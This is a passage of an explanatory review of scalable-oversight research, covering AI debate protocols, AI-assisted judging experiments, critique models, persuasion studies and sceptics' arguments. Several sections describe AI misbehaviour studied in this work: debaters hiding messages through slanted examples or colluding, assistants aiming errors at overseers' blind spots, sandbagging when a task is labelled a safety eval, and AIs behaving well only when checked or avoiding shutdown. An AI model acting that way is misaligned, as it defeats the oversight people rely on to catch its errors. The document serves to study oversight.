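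If the claimant instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single error overturns the majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50. Under the new rule, the challenger wins by showing that the argument is this sensitive to a single error. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable for arguments built on fuzzy human judgements, because nobody should put much trust in a conclusion that flips when one judgement changes.

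Debate saves more checking when each piece of evidence rests on further evidence. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 end points to check. If the claimant asserts a two-thirds majority every time, random choices catch a lie with probability at least 1/64 per debate, and about 190 repetitions raise that to 95%. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, a stronger guarantee than the earlier prover-estimator debate gave for the same class of problems. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

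Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate may be unrealistic because it needs two equally able AIs with the right incentives, at least one of them truthful. They show that a single AI is enough when the conclusion would still hold if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, because the judge can then check a random sample. When the conclusion depends on every answer being right, a judge with a single AI would have to check them all. A rival AI therefore helps most when one error would invalidate the conclusion, but in those cases it has to know where the error is.

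### What the judge has to get right

Most of these proofs treat human judgement as the standard of truth. They can allow for disagreement between people, but if everyone shares a bias, the "correct" answer will be biased too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

Irving and colleagues also worry that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A debater might open with a falsehood that the judge has believed for years. The rules also require some unnatural discipline from the judge. Refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, so the judge has to ignore a second point even if it was more moving and nobody answered it.

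The judge may even have to rule on a step full of unfamiliar words. In one example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs debate a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow the dispute to whether one kind of object is unique, and agree on premises that plainly imply it is. A judge who has never heard of these objects can still see that the conclusion follows. The researchers expect readers to find this uncomfortable, and say that only experiments can show whether people can judge such steps. Those experiments have begun. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares human judges with AI ones.

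A judge who reaches the right verdict may still be misled about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win honestly in many ways, and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to winning. Suppose two AIs debate whether a bridge is safe. The winner is right, but all the examples it chooses make one contractor look careless. The opponent gains nothing by objecting, because the slant doesn't affect who wins. In a mathematical model of doubly-efficient debate, Holland and colleagues show that slants too small to cost a debater the win can add up to a substantial hidden message over many rounds.

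### What economists know about advocates

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. Their information is verifiable, so these people can withhold facts but not invent them, much like an AI restricted to genuine quotations.

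A sophisticated decision-maker may not need any competition between the parties. Someone who knows which facts matter and what each party wants can treat silence as an admission. If the AI arguing for greed never mentions the pilot's health, there is probably something about his health that hurts its case. But a reader who doesn't know that health is relevant can't draw this inference, and for such a reader Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough either. It does work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because then whatever one side wants to hide, the other wants to reveal. (It also works if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, which is not an overseer's situation.)

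Two drug companies arguing over whose pill is better will each bring up the other's side effects, but neither will mention that most patients recover without a pill. Debate's zero-sum reward is meant to give the debaters opposed interests, but it makes them opponents only over the verdict. If two copies of one model share some other aim, as in Holland and colleagues' scenario, neither has a reason to expose it.

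Milgrom and Roberts studied whether informed parties reveal what they know. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked who will gather that information. Suppose a client can't observe how hard an investigator works and can only base the fee on the final decision. If the fee depends on the client acting, an investigator who has found good evidence for one course of action has no reason to look for evidence against it, since the two might cancel out and leave the client doing nothing. If the fee depends on the client doing nothing, the investigator needn't look at all. Two advocates, each paid when their own side wins, will both search. An AI rewarded according to the judge's verdict is in a similar position to the investigator. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to clients who can also pay for the information itself, and again partisans cost less than impartial experts.

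Advocates may withhold information, though. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) found that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker works harder to gather information but discloses less of it. A second advocate makes up for this only if it finds what the first one hides.

The rule for picking a winner also matters. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists submit historical examples, and one who submits an example that doesn't fit loses immediately. But if each needs only one example, both will find a real one and the politician learns nothing. The reader likewise learns nothing from the two genuine quotations about the pilot.

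A better rule would require one economist to state the totals and let the other challenge them, as in the debate about primes. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar rule for weighing evidence in general. They are confident that it works when the pieces of evidence combine by something as simple as addition, but unsure otherwise, so it might not work for the clues to a pilot's motives, which can't be added up.

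### Judge or moderator

Unlike a moderator, the judge in the 2018 game neither chooses the questions nor decides when to stop. Irving and colleagues leave stopping to the debaters, who know what is still to come, because a judge might stop too early. In the vacation debate, the judge might have settled on Bali after the second statement, or on Alaska after the third, and felt sure both times. The debate instead continues until one debater gives up. But a losing debater may have more to gain from confusing the judge or stalling than from giving up, whereas a moderator could cut such a debater off. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, find these incentives even in a very simple mathematical model.

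Moderators and judges also apply different standards of proof. Bowman wants a moderator to insist on something close to a proof, but the judge in the 2018 game sees only one path through a large argument and trusts the rest because a capable rival chose not to attack it. This lets the judge handle much longer arguments, but how far the judge can trust the unseen parts depends on how good the rival is.

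Defenders of debate accept this because they don't think a person can reliably find the flaw. Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, a method in which a human breaks a question into smaller ones, an AI answers them, and the human combines the answers. In its basic form, amplification needs a human, or a model trained to imitate one, who knows what to ask. Suppose a traveller has 1,024 possible destinations and can only compare two at a time. Finding the best one by knockout tournament would take ten rounds and 1,023 comparisons. In a debate, the challenger names the strongest alternative and the traveller makes one comparison. A rival debater also improves during training along with its opponent, while a human questioner's skill stays roughly the same.

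### Why not peer review?

In peer review, editors don't assign one reviewer to attack a paper and another to defend it, so why should AIs be assigned opposing sides in a debate?

In the 2018 game, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Experimenters assign sides because they need a dishonest debater to test the method against. In the later protocols, the challenger must dispute the claim, but it has no winning move if the claim is true and well defended. The challenger is more like a reviewer paid for each real error than a lawyer representing a client.

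One could copy peer review more closely by rewarding both AIs whenever both are honest. Irving and colleagues considered and rejected this because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the AIs could collude by making consistent but false statements. A journal editor can often spot a bad review, but a non-expert overseer can't reliably spot such collusion.

The objection is stronger when applied to evidence. Scientific conclusions often rest on many weak studies taken together, so if one refuted point can decide the debate, one bad study out of thirty could defeat a sound conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters say how confident they are in each point, so that a weak study counts against them only if they overstated their confidence in it. They concede, however, that people are often poor judges of probabilistic arguments. Li and colleagues' rule also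 helps, since it favours conclusions that would still hold without a few of the studies. But two AIs debating existing studies produce no new data, whereas scientists can also settle a dispute by repeating the experiment.

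## The case for working with an AI assistant

To test a debate about the pilot, experimenters need an AI that will argue for the wrong answer, and that AI will persuade some judges. An assistant doesn't have to defend a side, and a reader who wants to hear both can ask it for the best case for each. People already use chatbots this way, so nobody has to train two opposing debaters first.

Assistance can be a free conversation, in which the overseer asks whatever they like, or a written critique, which lists possible flaws in an answer and leaves the overseer to decide which are real. It can also be a fact-checking aid, which collects evidence about a claim for a rater, someone a developer pays to judge a model's outputs. All three depend on it being easier to check something than to find it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives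 the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to verify than to discover.

### Exams and stories

Bowman and colleagues ran the founding experiment on free conversation in 2022, using two sets of four-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws on school, university and professional exams, and mostly tests knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories like the pilot's, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes for each story question and no time limit on the exam questions. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that Anthropic had trained to be helpful.

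Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it or any other source. The researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well alone. One scored 84% on the exams and seemed unusually good at trivia, while the other scored 89% on the stories and seemed to be a speed-reader. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but dropping these two also made it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. The remaining eight people produced these results:

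| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On the exam questions, participants often asked the assistant for definitions and background facts before asking the exam question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them. They also put each choice to it as a separate true-or-false question, wiping its memory in between. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them. This worked less well for questions of interpretation, because the assistant tended to invent things or read too much into weak hints.

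The assistant made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exams, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points, though on the stories that error fell from 17 to 7. Even when the four people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on exams and 88% on stories.

In a 1939 experiment, the psychologist Kurt Lewin and colleagues compared styles of leadership, and one participant had to say which style got the most work out of people. The participant asked the assistant, in separate conversations, whether it was the laissez-faire style and whether it was the authoritarian one. The assistant said no both times and gave fluent reasons, so the participant chose "democratic". The correct answer was "authoritarian". The two replies were slightly inconsistent about which style got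 the most work done, but someone who doesn't know the experiment could easily miss that. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

### Answer what you know, defer on the rest

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked for signs that the questioning had worked. On the exam questions, participants who ended up right had sent fewer messages (an average of 4.5) than those who ended up wrong (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people hadn't consulted the assistant and lower when they had reset the conversation. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

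People probably ask the model more when a question is hard, so this doesn't show that asking does harm. But it fits a much simpler strategy than cross-examination, in which people answer the questions they know and copy the model's answers to the rest.

Suppose a person faces 100 four-choice questions, knows the subject of 40, and gets 38 of those right (95%). Guessing on the other 60 would add 15, for a total of 53%. The model gets 70% right on both the familiar and the unfamiliar questions. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model's answers to the other 60, the total is 38 + 42, or 80%. This is better than either would score alone, but the person catches none of the model's 18 errors on the unfamiliar questions.

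The pair's advantage over the model is the share of questions the person knows, multiplied by how much more accurate the person is than the model on those questions. Here that is 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.70), or 10 percentage points. The advantage falls to zero if the model is right 95% of the time, and if it is right 99% of the time, the person lowers the score by trusting their own knowledge.

The strategy comes close to reproducing the exam result in the table. If people are right 95% of the time on questions they know and guess on the rest, an unaided score of 57% means that they know about 46% of the questions. If they copy the model on the rest, and it is right 57% of the time on those, they score 75%, which is what people scored with the assistant. Other mixtures of knowledge and questioning could produce the same total, so the match doesn't prove that anyone worked this way. Recchia and colleagues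 say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. They don't think it explains the story results, because nobody already knows an obscure story. In that task, people and the assistant divided the work, with the assistant finding passages for people to read.

### Two attempts to do better

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few laypeople could answer unaided, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, without access to the web. The researchers taught them the tricks that Bowman's participants had found useful, and gave each person three questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly and one that it didn't.

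Accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the model's own 75%. Each person faced one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of the 192, the person exposed the error by drawing out contradictory statements, piecing the answer together from the model's replies, or both. But the overall score implies that people also rejected roughly 18% of the model's correct answers, and those losses outweighed the gains.

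Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better than the others on questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

In the second experiment, described in the opening section, 106 people researched GPT-4's answers online. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. Half of them received tips, a list of six things to look up. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, the list included the exact meanings of the two candidate verbs.

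Participants' written explanations suggest why they failed to beat the model and grew more confident even in its wrong answers. Many searched for something that contradicted the AI, didn't find it, and counted that as support. One person who had been misled reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

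People could detect the AI's errors to some extent, since they moved less towards its answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Paying them for correct answers made little difference. A later wave of participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still grew during research.

Ten more people did the same task with web search but no AI, and averaged 73%, as good as the assisted groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. This group was tiny and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, but the result raises the possibility that seeing an answer first makes people who are good at research do worse.

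### Critics

A critic writes down what is wrong with an answer, so the overseer doesn't have to know what to ask. A 2022 forum post, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, calls this kind of help "a critical step" in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems.

The post was a response to work by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models both to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One critique was that a summary had set a story in a medieval kingdom when the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, readers with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

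Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. But the researchers found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A model could rate a summary as flawed without being able to say why, so an overseer would have no stated flaw to check and would have to take the rating on trust.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried the idea on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, then compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they had trained to find faults. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than the reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. One program was supposed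 to open files only in a folder called "safedir", but it checked only that the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could create another folder whose name also began with "safedir".

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. When reviewers edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They mainly filtered out false alarms, often deleting its comments but seldom adding their own.

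Critics have since become far more capable, but *Tampered ML* (2026) found that frontier models still miss many flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments. Each model compared two proposals that differed by a single planted flaw and chose the one it judged sounder. Its choice depended partly on which proposal came first. Models also favoured specific, conventional proposals with openly stated procedures, even when the flaw lay in those features. Real proposals don't come with a flawless version for comparison, so these results probably overstate how well the models would find flaws in practice.

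Another risk is that everyone who reads the same critique will make the same mistake. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, working separately, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to prove much, but if the critique produced the agreement, an editor who counts the four similar ratings as independent opinions is overestimating the evidence.

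### Evidence without a verdict

People over-rely on an assistant when they accept mistakes they would have avoided alone, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct answers. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind explains that average accuracy can hide both problems. An assistant may raise raters' overall accuracy while making them worse on the cases it gets wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" persuasive explanations might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

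In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how to present an assistant's work to avoid this. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and built an AI to check their accuracy. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

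The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. Only one significantly raised their average accuracy. It showed them the search results and selected quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. On sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, this raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without help. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly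 less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. A version with two opposing reports, like a very short debate, made no difference either way.

A quotation from a web page can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who saw only the evidence benefited from the AI's searching but still had to make up their own minds. With their help on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This is better than Recchia and colleagues could achieve, probably mainly because the AI's confidence showed where people were needed.

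In a later round, the evidence no longer helped raters, after practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Practice may also explain some of the 91.3%, because the researchers had opened that test to people from earlier rounds.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar division of labour on a wider range of questions, including science, long texts and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9%, and adding people's answers where its confidence was low raised this to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78%. The AI's confidence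 was a poor guide to which questions only people got right, and no guide at all on the deception tasks.

People also saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions rather than catching its errors.

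Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with some tasks but not with detecting deception. When given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, GPT-5-mini produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was being deceptive.

### Errors aimed at the overseer

In the deferral example, the assistant's errors are spread evenly over the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. Suppose instead that the assistant still gets 70 of the 100 questions right, but makes all 30 errors on the 60 unfamiliar ones. The person gets 38 right from their own knowledge and 30 by deferring, for a total of 68%, which is worse than the assistant alone and 12 points below the original result. The person has no warning of this, because the assistant is right on every question they can check.

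Assistance therefore requires an assistant whose errors are not aimed at the overseer's weak spots, because someone working with a single assistant has no rival AI to expose such errors. Debate is designed to work without this requirement.

An assistant's errors can exploit human biases even if it intends no harm. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model trained on human approval may learn to produce flaws that take advantage of its raters' biases.

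The methods that worked best in these experiments are all vulnerable to this. Looking for contradictions fails against a model that never contradicts itself, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. Showing only evidence fails if the assistant quotes the line about the crates and leaves out the one about the fever. Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure fails if it gives the same false verdict every time, because its confidence will then be high and no person will see the case.

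One response is to add an assistant that works only for the overseer. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model reads a person's conversation with an AI that may be trying to manipulate them. After each turn, it either sends the person a private warning or stays silent. This provides some of the opposition found in debate without asking anyone to argue for a falsehood. But the person has to trust the warden, which is a problem if it shares the blind spots or aims of the AI it is watching.

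Another approach is to have the assistant produce something the overseer can test. Steinhardt's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) sets out a plan for an assistant that turns questions about an AI's behaviour into short programs. For example, to find out whether a model deliberately does worse when it thinks it is being tested, a program gives the model the same tasks with and without a "safety eval" label and compares the quality of the replies. Anyone can rerun the program, so the overseer doesn't have to take the assistant's word for the result. In this example, though, one AI writes the tasks and another grades the replies. The overseer also has to judge whether the program measures what they wanted to know, and someone who can't read code would need help with that.

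## The case that non-experts cannot do the job

Sceptics don't think consulting more AIs, however many, helps an overseer who can't read code. The overseer could ask a second AI whether the program measures the right thing, and a third whether the second is right, but would eventually have to decide which one to believe, and that takes the knowledge they lack.

Sceptics begin by arguing that a judge who can't check an AI's answers during training will reward whatever convinces them, and that a capable enough AI will learn what that is. While the AI is only a little ahead of the judge, the most convincing answer will usually be the true one, but once the gap is large enough, it no longer will be. On this view, adding speakers or changing the order in which they speak can't prevent the problem, because neither gives the judge the missing knowledge.

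### Learning to beat a weak opponent

One of the clearest illustrations comes from Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal and is now chief scientist of Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligent AI. An interviewer from the 80,000 Hours podcast suggested to him that superhuman Go programs had caused no serious problem. Irving answered that a program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength "will quickly learn to be a bad Go player", because it learns moves that exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to anyone strong. Irving, a former amateur of about first-dan level, noticed his own game getting worse after he played too many much weaker people.

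Suppose a trick move gains ten points if the opponent misreads it and loses five if they don't, while a sound move always gains two. Against an opponent who misreads the trick 80% of the time, the trick gains seven points on average, so training will favour it. Against one who misreads it only 5% of the time, it loses more than four points on average, but this weakness can't be seen in the program's results against the weaker opponent.

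A misleading argument can work on a non-expert judge the way a trick move works on a weak opponent. Even a good judge is vulnerable to an AI that can try enough arguments. If a judge rejects 99% of false arguments, an AI that tries 500 unrelated ones has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one accepted. Training then rewards the AI for using that argument again.

Debate is meant to prevent this by pitting the AI against an opponent that improves as fast as it does. This works in Go, where the rules determine who has won, so two programs can improve by playing each other even if nobody understands their moves. In a debate, the judge decides who has won. If the judge misreads both a false argument and the reply to it, the debaters will only get better at exploiting the mistake. Sceptics doubt that people can recognise an error far beyond their understanding, even after an opposing AI has pointed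 it out.

Nobody knows how large the gap has to be. Irving expects a "phase shift" around human level, because developers have so far trained models that are weaker than people in many ways, and people could still judge much of what those models did. There may be little time to notice the change. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues point out in *The Problem* (2025) that Go programs took about a year to go from never beating a professional in a match to never losing to one.

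### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests how good AI is at finding what convinces people by comparing it with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments, with plans published in advance, covering 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuaders were AIs, ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, or elite competitive debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

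The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and in the same experiment the AIs moved them 6.0 points more than the debaters did. The AIs also beat professional canvassers at changing opinions and raising money. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

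Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

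The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Those claims didn't have to be accurate. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and deploys the AI, but oversight relies on the audience to check accuracy.

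Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline doesn't help an overseer who has to approve an answer at the end of the conversation. Limiting the length of messages might help, and the 2018 debate game already does this. But even when its messages were limited, the AI was as persuasive as elite debaters who had trained against it.

These experiments support the claim that a strong system can find what convinces people, but they don't test debate. Each person talked to one persuader, with no equally able opponent to point out the false claims among the 37 or supply what the persuader had left out, so the setup was closer to consultancy. The listeners also had no training as judges. Because policy questions have no answer key, the results can't show whether the AI moved people away from the truth.

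Persuasive AI can also be accurate. Earlier work by Hackenburg and others found that the most persuasive models and prompts produced less accurate claims. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in that work, and 95.7% of the newer chatbot's claims passed a test of accuracy. This is encouraging, although true claims can still mislead.

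### Hiring an expert you can't assess

People also depend on experts they can't fully check when they hire a builder or a surgeon. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this should worry us, because a buyer who can't judge quality can't make up for their lack of knowledge by hiring an expert.

Wentworth gives the example of an uncle with a septic-tank business who paid a developer for a simple app to keep track of customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. The uncle could see that, but he couldn't tell a competent developer from an incompetent one before hiring one, and he couldn't afford to keep paying for apps until he got a good one. He may not have known how much better the app could have been.

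Hiring someone to choose the developer doesn't solve the problem, because the uncle would then have to judge the adviser. Wentworth makes the same objection to plans to have one AI align another and a third AI check the work. On this view, moderation, debate and assistance are all ways of hiring advisers, and more advice doesn't help someone who can't tell good advice from bad.

An obvious objection is that outsourcing often works. No single person could design an iPhone or an airliner, yet companies make both. Wentworth answers that the person in charge needs to be able to do any one part of the job, not all of it at once. Wentworth also argues that buyers without such knowledge mostly do well with standardised products. A patient may not be able to tell a drug from a placebo, but other doctors have some idea which treatments work and can spot a colleague who gets it wrong.

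A better reply is that many results are far easier to check than to produce. President Kennedy couldn't have designed a rocket, but he could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back, and anyone could have seen whether a team had done it. If a larger task can be split into parts that each have such a test, a non-expert can buy the parts one at a time. Where no test exists, money doesn't help. Louis XV was rich, but eighteenth-century medicine had no standard way to test whether a smallpox treatment worked.

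In the debate about primes, the judge couldn't check the count, but a rival AI reduced the dispute to a single number that the judge could check. So an arrangement of speakers can sometimes make up for what the judge doesn't know. The sceptic has to argue that the important questions differ from this one, either because they don't split into checkable parts or because the rival can't find the faulty part.

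Whether an AI can be trusted may be such a question. A rocket that misses the Moon has obviously failed, but an AI that behaves well only when people can check its behavior will pass every test they know how to set. Splitting the question into parts doesn't help if each part passes its check and the fault lies in how the parts fit together.

Wentworth thinks buyers can still outsource work, but should learn more about the subject themselves, because the more they understand, the more they can safely hand over. His argument supports training overseers, as Bowman and Lanham also propose, rather than expecting a clever protocol to replace that training.

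### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *The Problem*, is among the best-known sceptics. In August 2026 he and Irving debated for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. According to the *Transcript* by gustaf (2026), they began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superintelligence was probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

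*The Problem* explains why Yudkowsky is so pessimistic. Bensinger and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if developers build such a system with anything like today's methods.

Yudkowsky also predicts that testing will mislead developers. They can train an AI out of plotting against them only in settings simple enough for them to see the plots, and he expects the AI to plot again in more complex settings. If developers keep trying new methods, he thinks they will eventually find one that seems to work everywhere they can check but fails elsewhere. This is the same problem as with the 500 arguments, except that the developers do the searching and mislead themselves.

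Irving agrees with much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any long-term goal has reason to gain power and avoid being shut down, is "basically the right story". Asked when developers should slow down, he said "now", and that the best time had already passed. He said that none of the oversight methods in use "definitely work at scale", partly because of obfuscated arguments, a problem for which he knows of no good solution.

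He doesn't trust good behaviour to carry over to new situations either. He recalled that Sparrow, a chatbot he had worked on at DeepMind, mostly avoided racism when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems.

They differ over whether anyone can fix this. Irving thinks the outcome may depend on how close a model is to good behaviour when it begins helping to supervise its own training. A model that starts close enough might get closer with each round of help, while one that starts too far away would drift further off. He wants to find out which training methods bring models closer before anyone relies on them. Resolution plans to do this with proofs about simplified mathematical models and with small experiments designed to trigger the failures he expects above human level. It is working across several fields, including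 complexity theory and philosophy, and doesn't need all of them to succeed.

This also partly answers Wentworth. A computer can check a proof however it was found, so Resolution can hand much of the search for proofs to AIs that nobody fully trusts. But someone still has to judge whether the simplified model resembles a real AI closely enough for the proof to matter, which a proof checker can't do.

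Irving's two co-authors on the 2018 proposal also hold different views. Paul Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, and hopes AIs will then work out the rest. Irving remembers Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, arguing in 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew.

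### What would change their minds

Sceptics expect judges to become less accurate once both debaters are far more capable than they are, while optimists expect the honest debater's advantage to hold or grow. Researchers could test this by adapting Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. They would need to use questions with known answers, add a second AI to argue the other side, and repeat the test with increasingly capable pairs of AIs.

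It also matters whether accuracy falls gradually or collapses suddenly as the gap in expertise widens. Developers could see a gradual decline and stop, but they could not foresee a sudden collapse from good results at today's level. Current models may be too weak to show which will happen. Irving says they manage only a few rounds of argument before their accuracy decays, whereas people can debate for hours.

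In a forum comment, Irving also described recent oversight experiments as too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and called for more studies with human participants. If such arguments decide 2% of debates, an experiment with 100 debates would contain two such debates on average, and would have a 13% chance of containing none. If judges already get 15 debates wrong for ordinary reasons, nobody looking only at the score would notice two more errors.

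An overseer may be useful without knowing the right answer. Wentworth's uncle couldn't pick a good developer, but he could tell that his app was slow. If overseers can reliably notice that something is wrong with an answer, they can at least refuse to accept it.

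## Can people notice errors they cannot verify?

In the earlier example, an AI falsely claimed that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024. Suppose someone who can't count them asks again in a fresh conversation, and the AI says 172. They now have a reason to doubt the first answer. They then look through the AI's list of primes and locate a flaw: it includes 1,001, which is divisible by 7. But they still don't know how many primes there are, because the list might contain other false primes, or might leave out a real one, which would offset the error in the count.

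Doubting an answer, finding its flaw and knowing the right answer are different things. Many oversight experiments don't distinguish them because they offer only two answers. If the options for a pilot's motive are greed and infection, a judge who rejects greed has to choose infection, so a judge with a vague suspicion scores as well as one who fully understands. Outside such experiments, rejecting an answer rarely reveals the right one. A nurse who doubts that 40 milligrams is the correct dose still doesn't know how much to give.

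### The novice and the two experts

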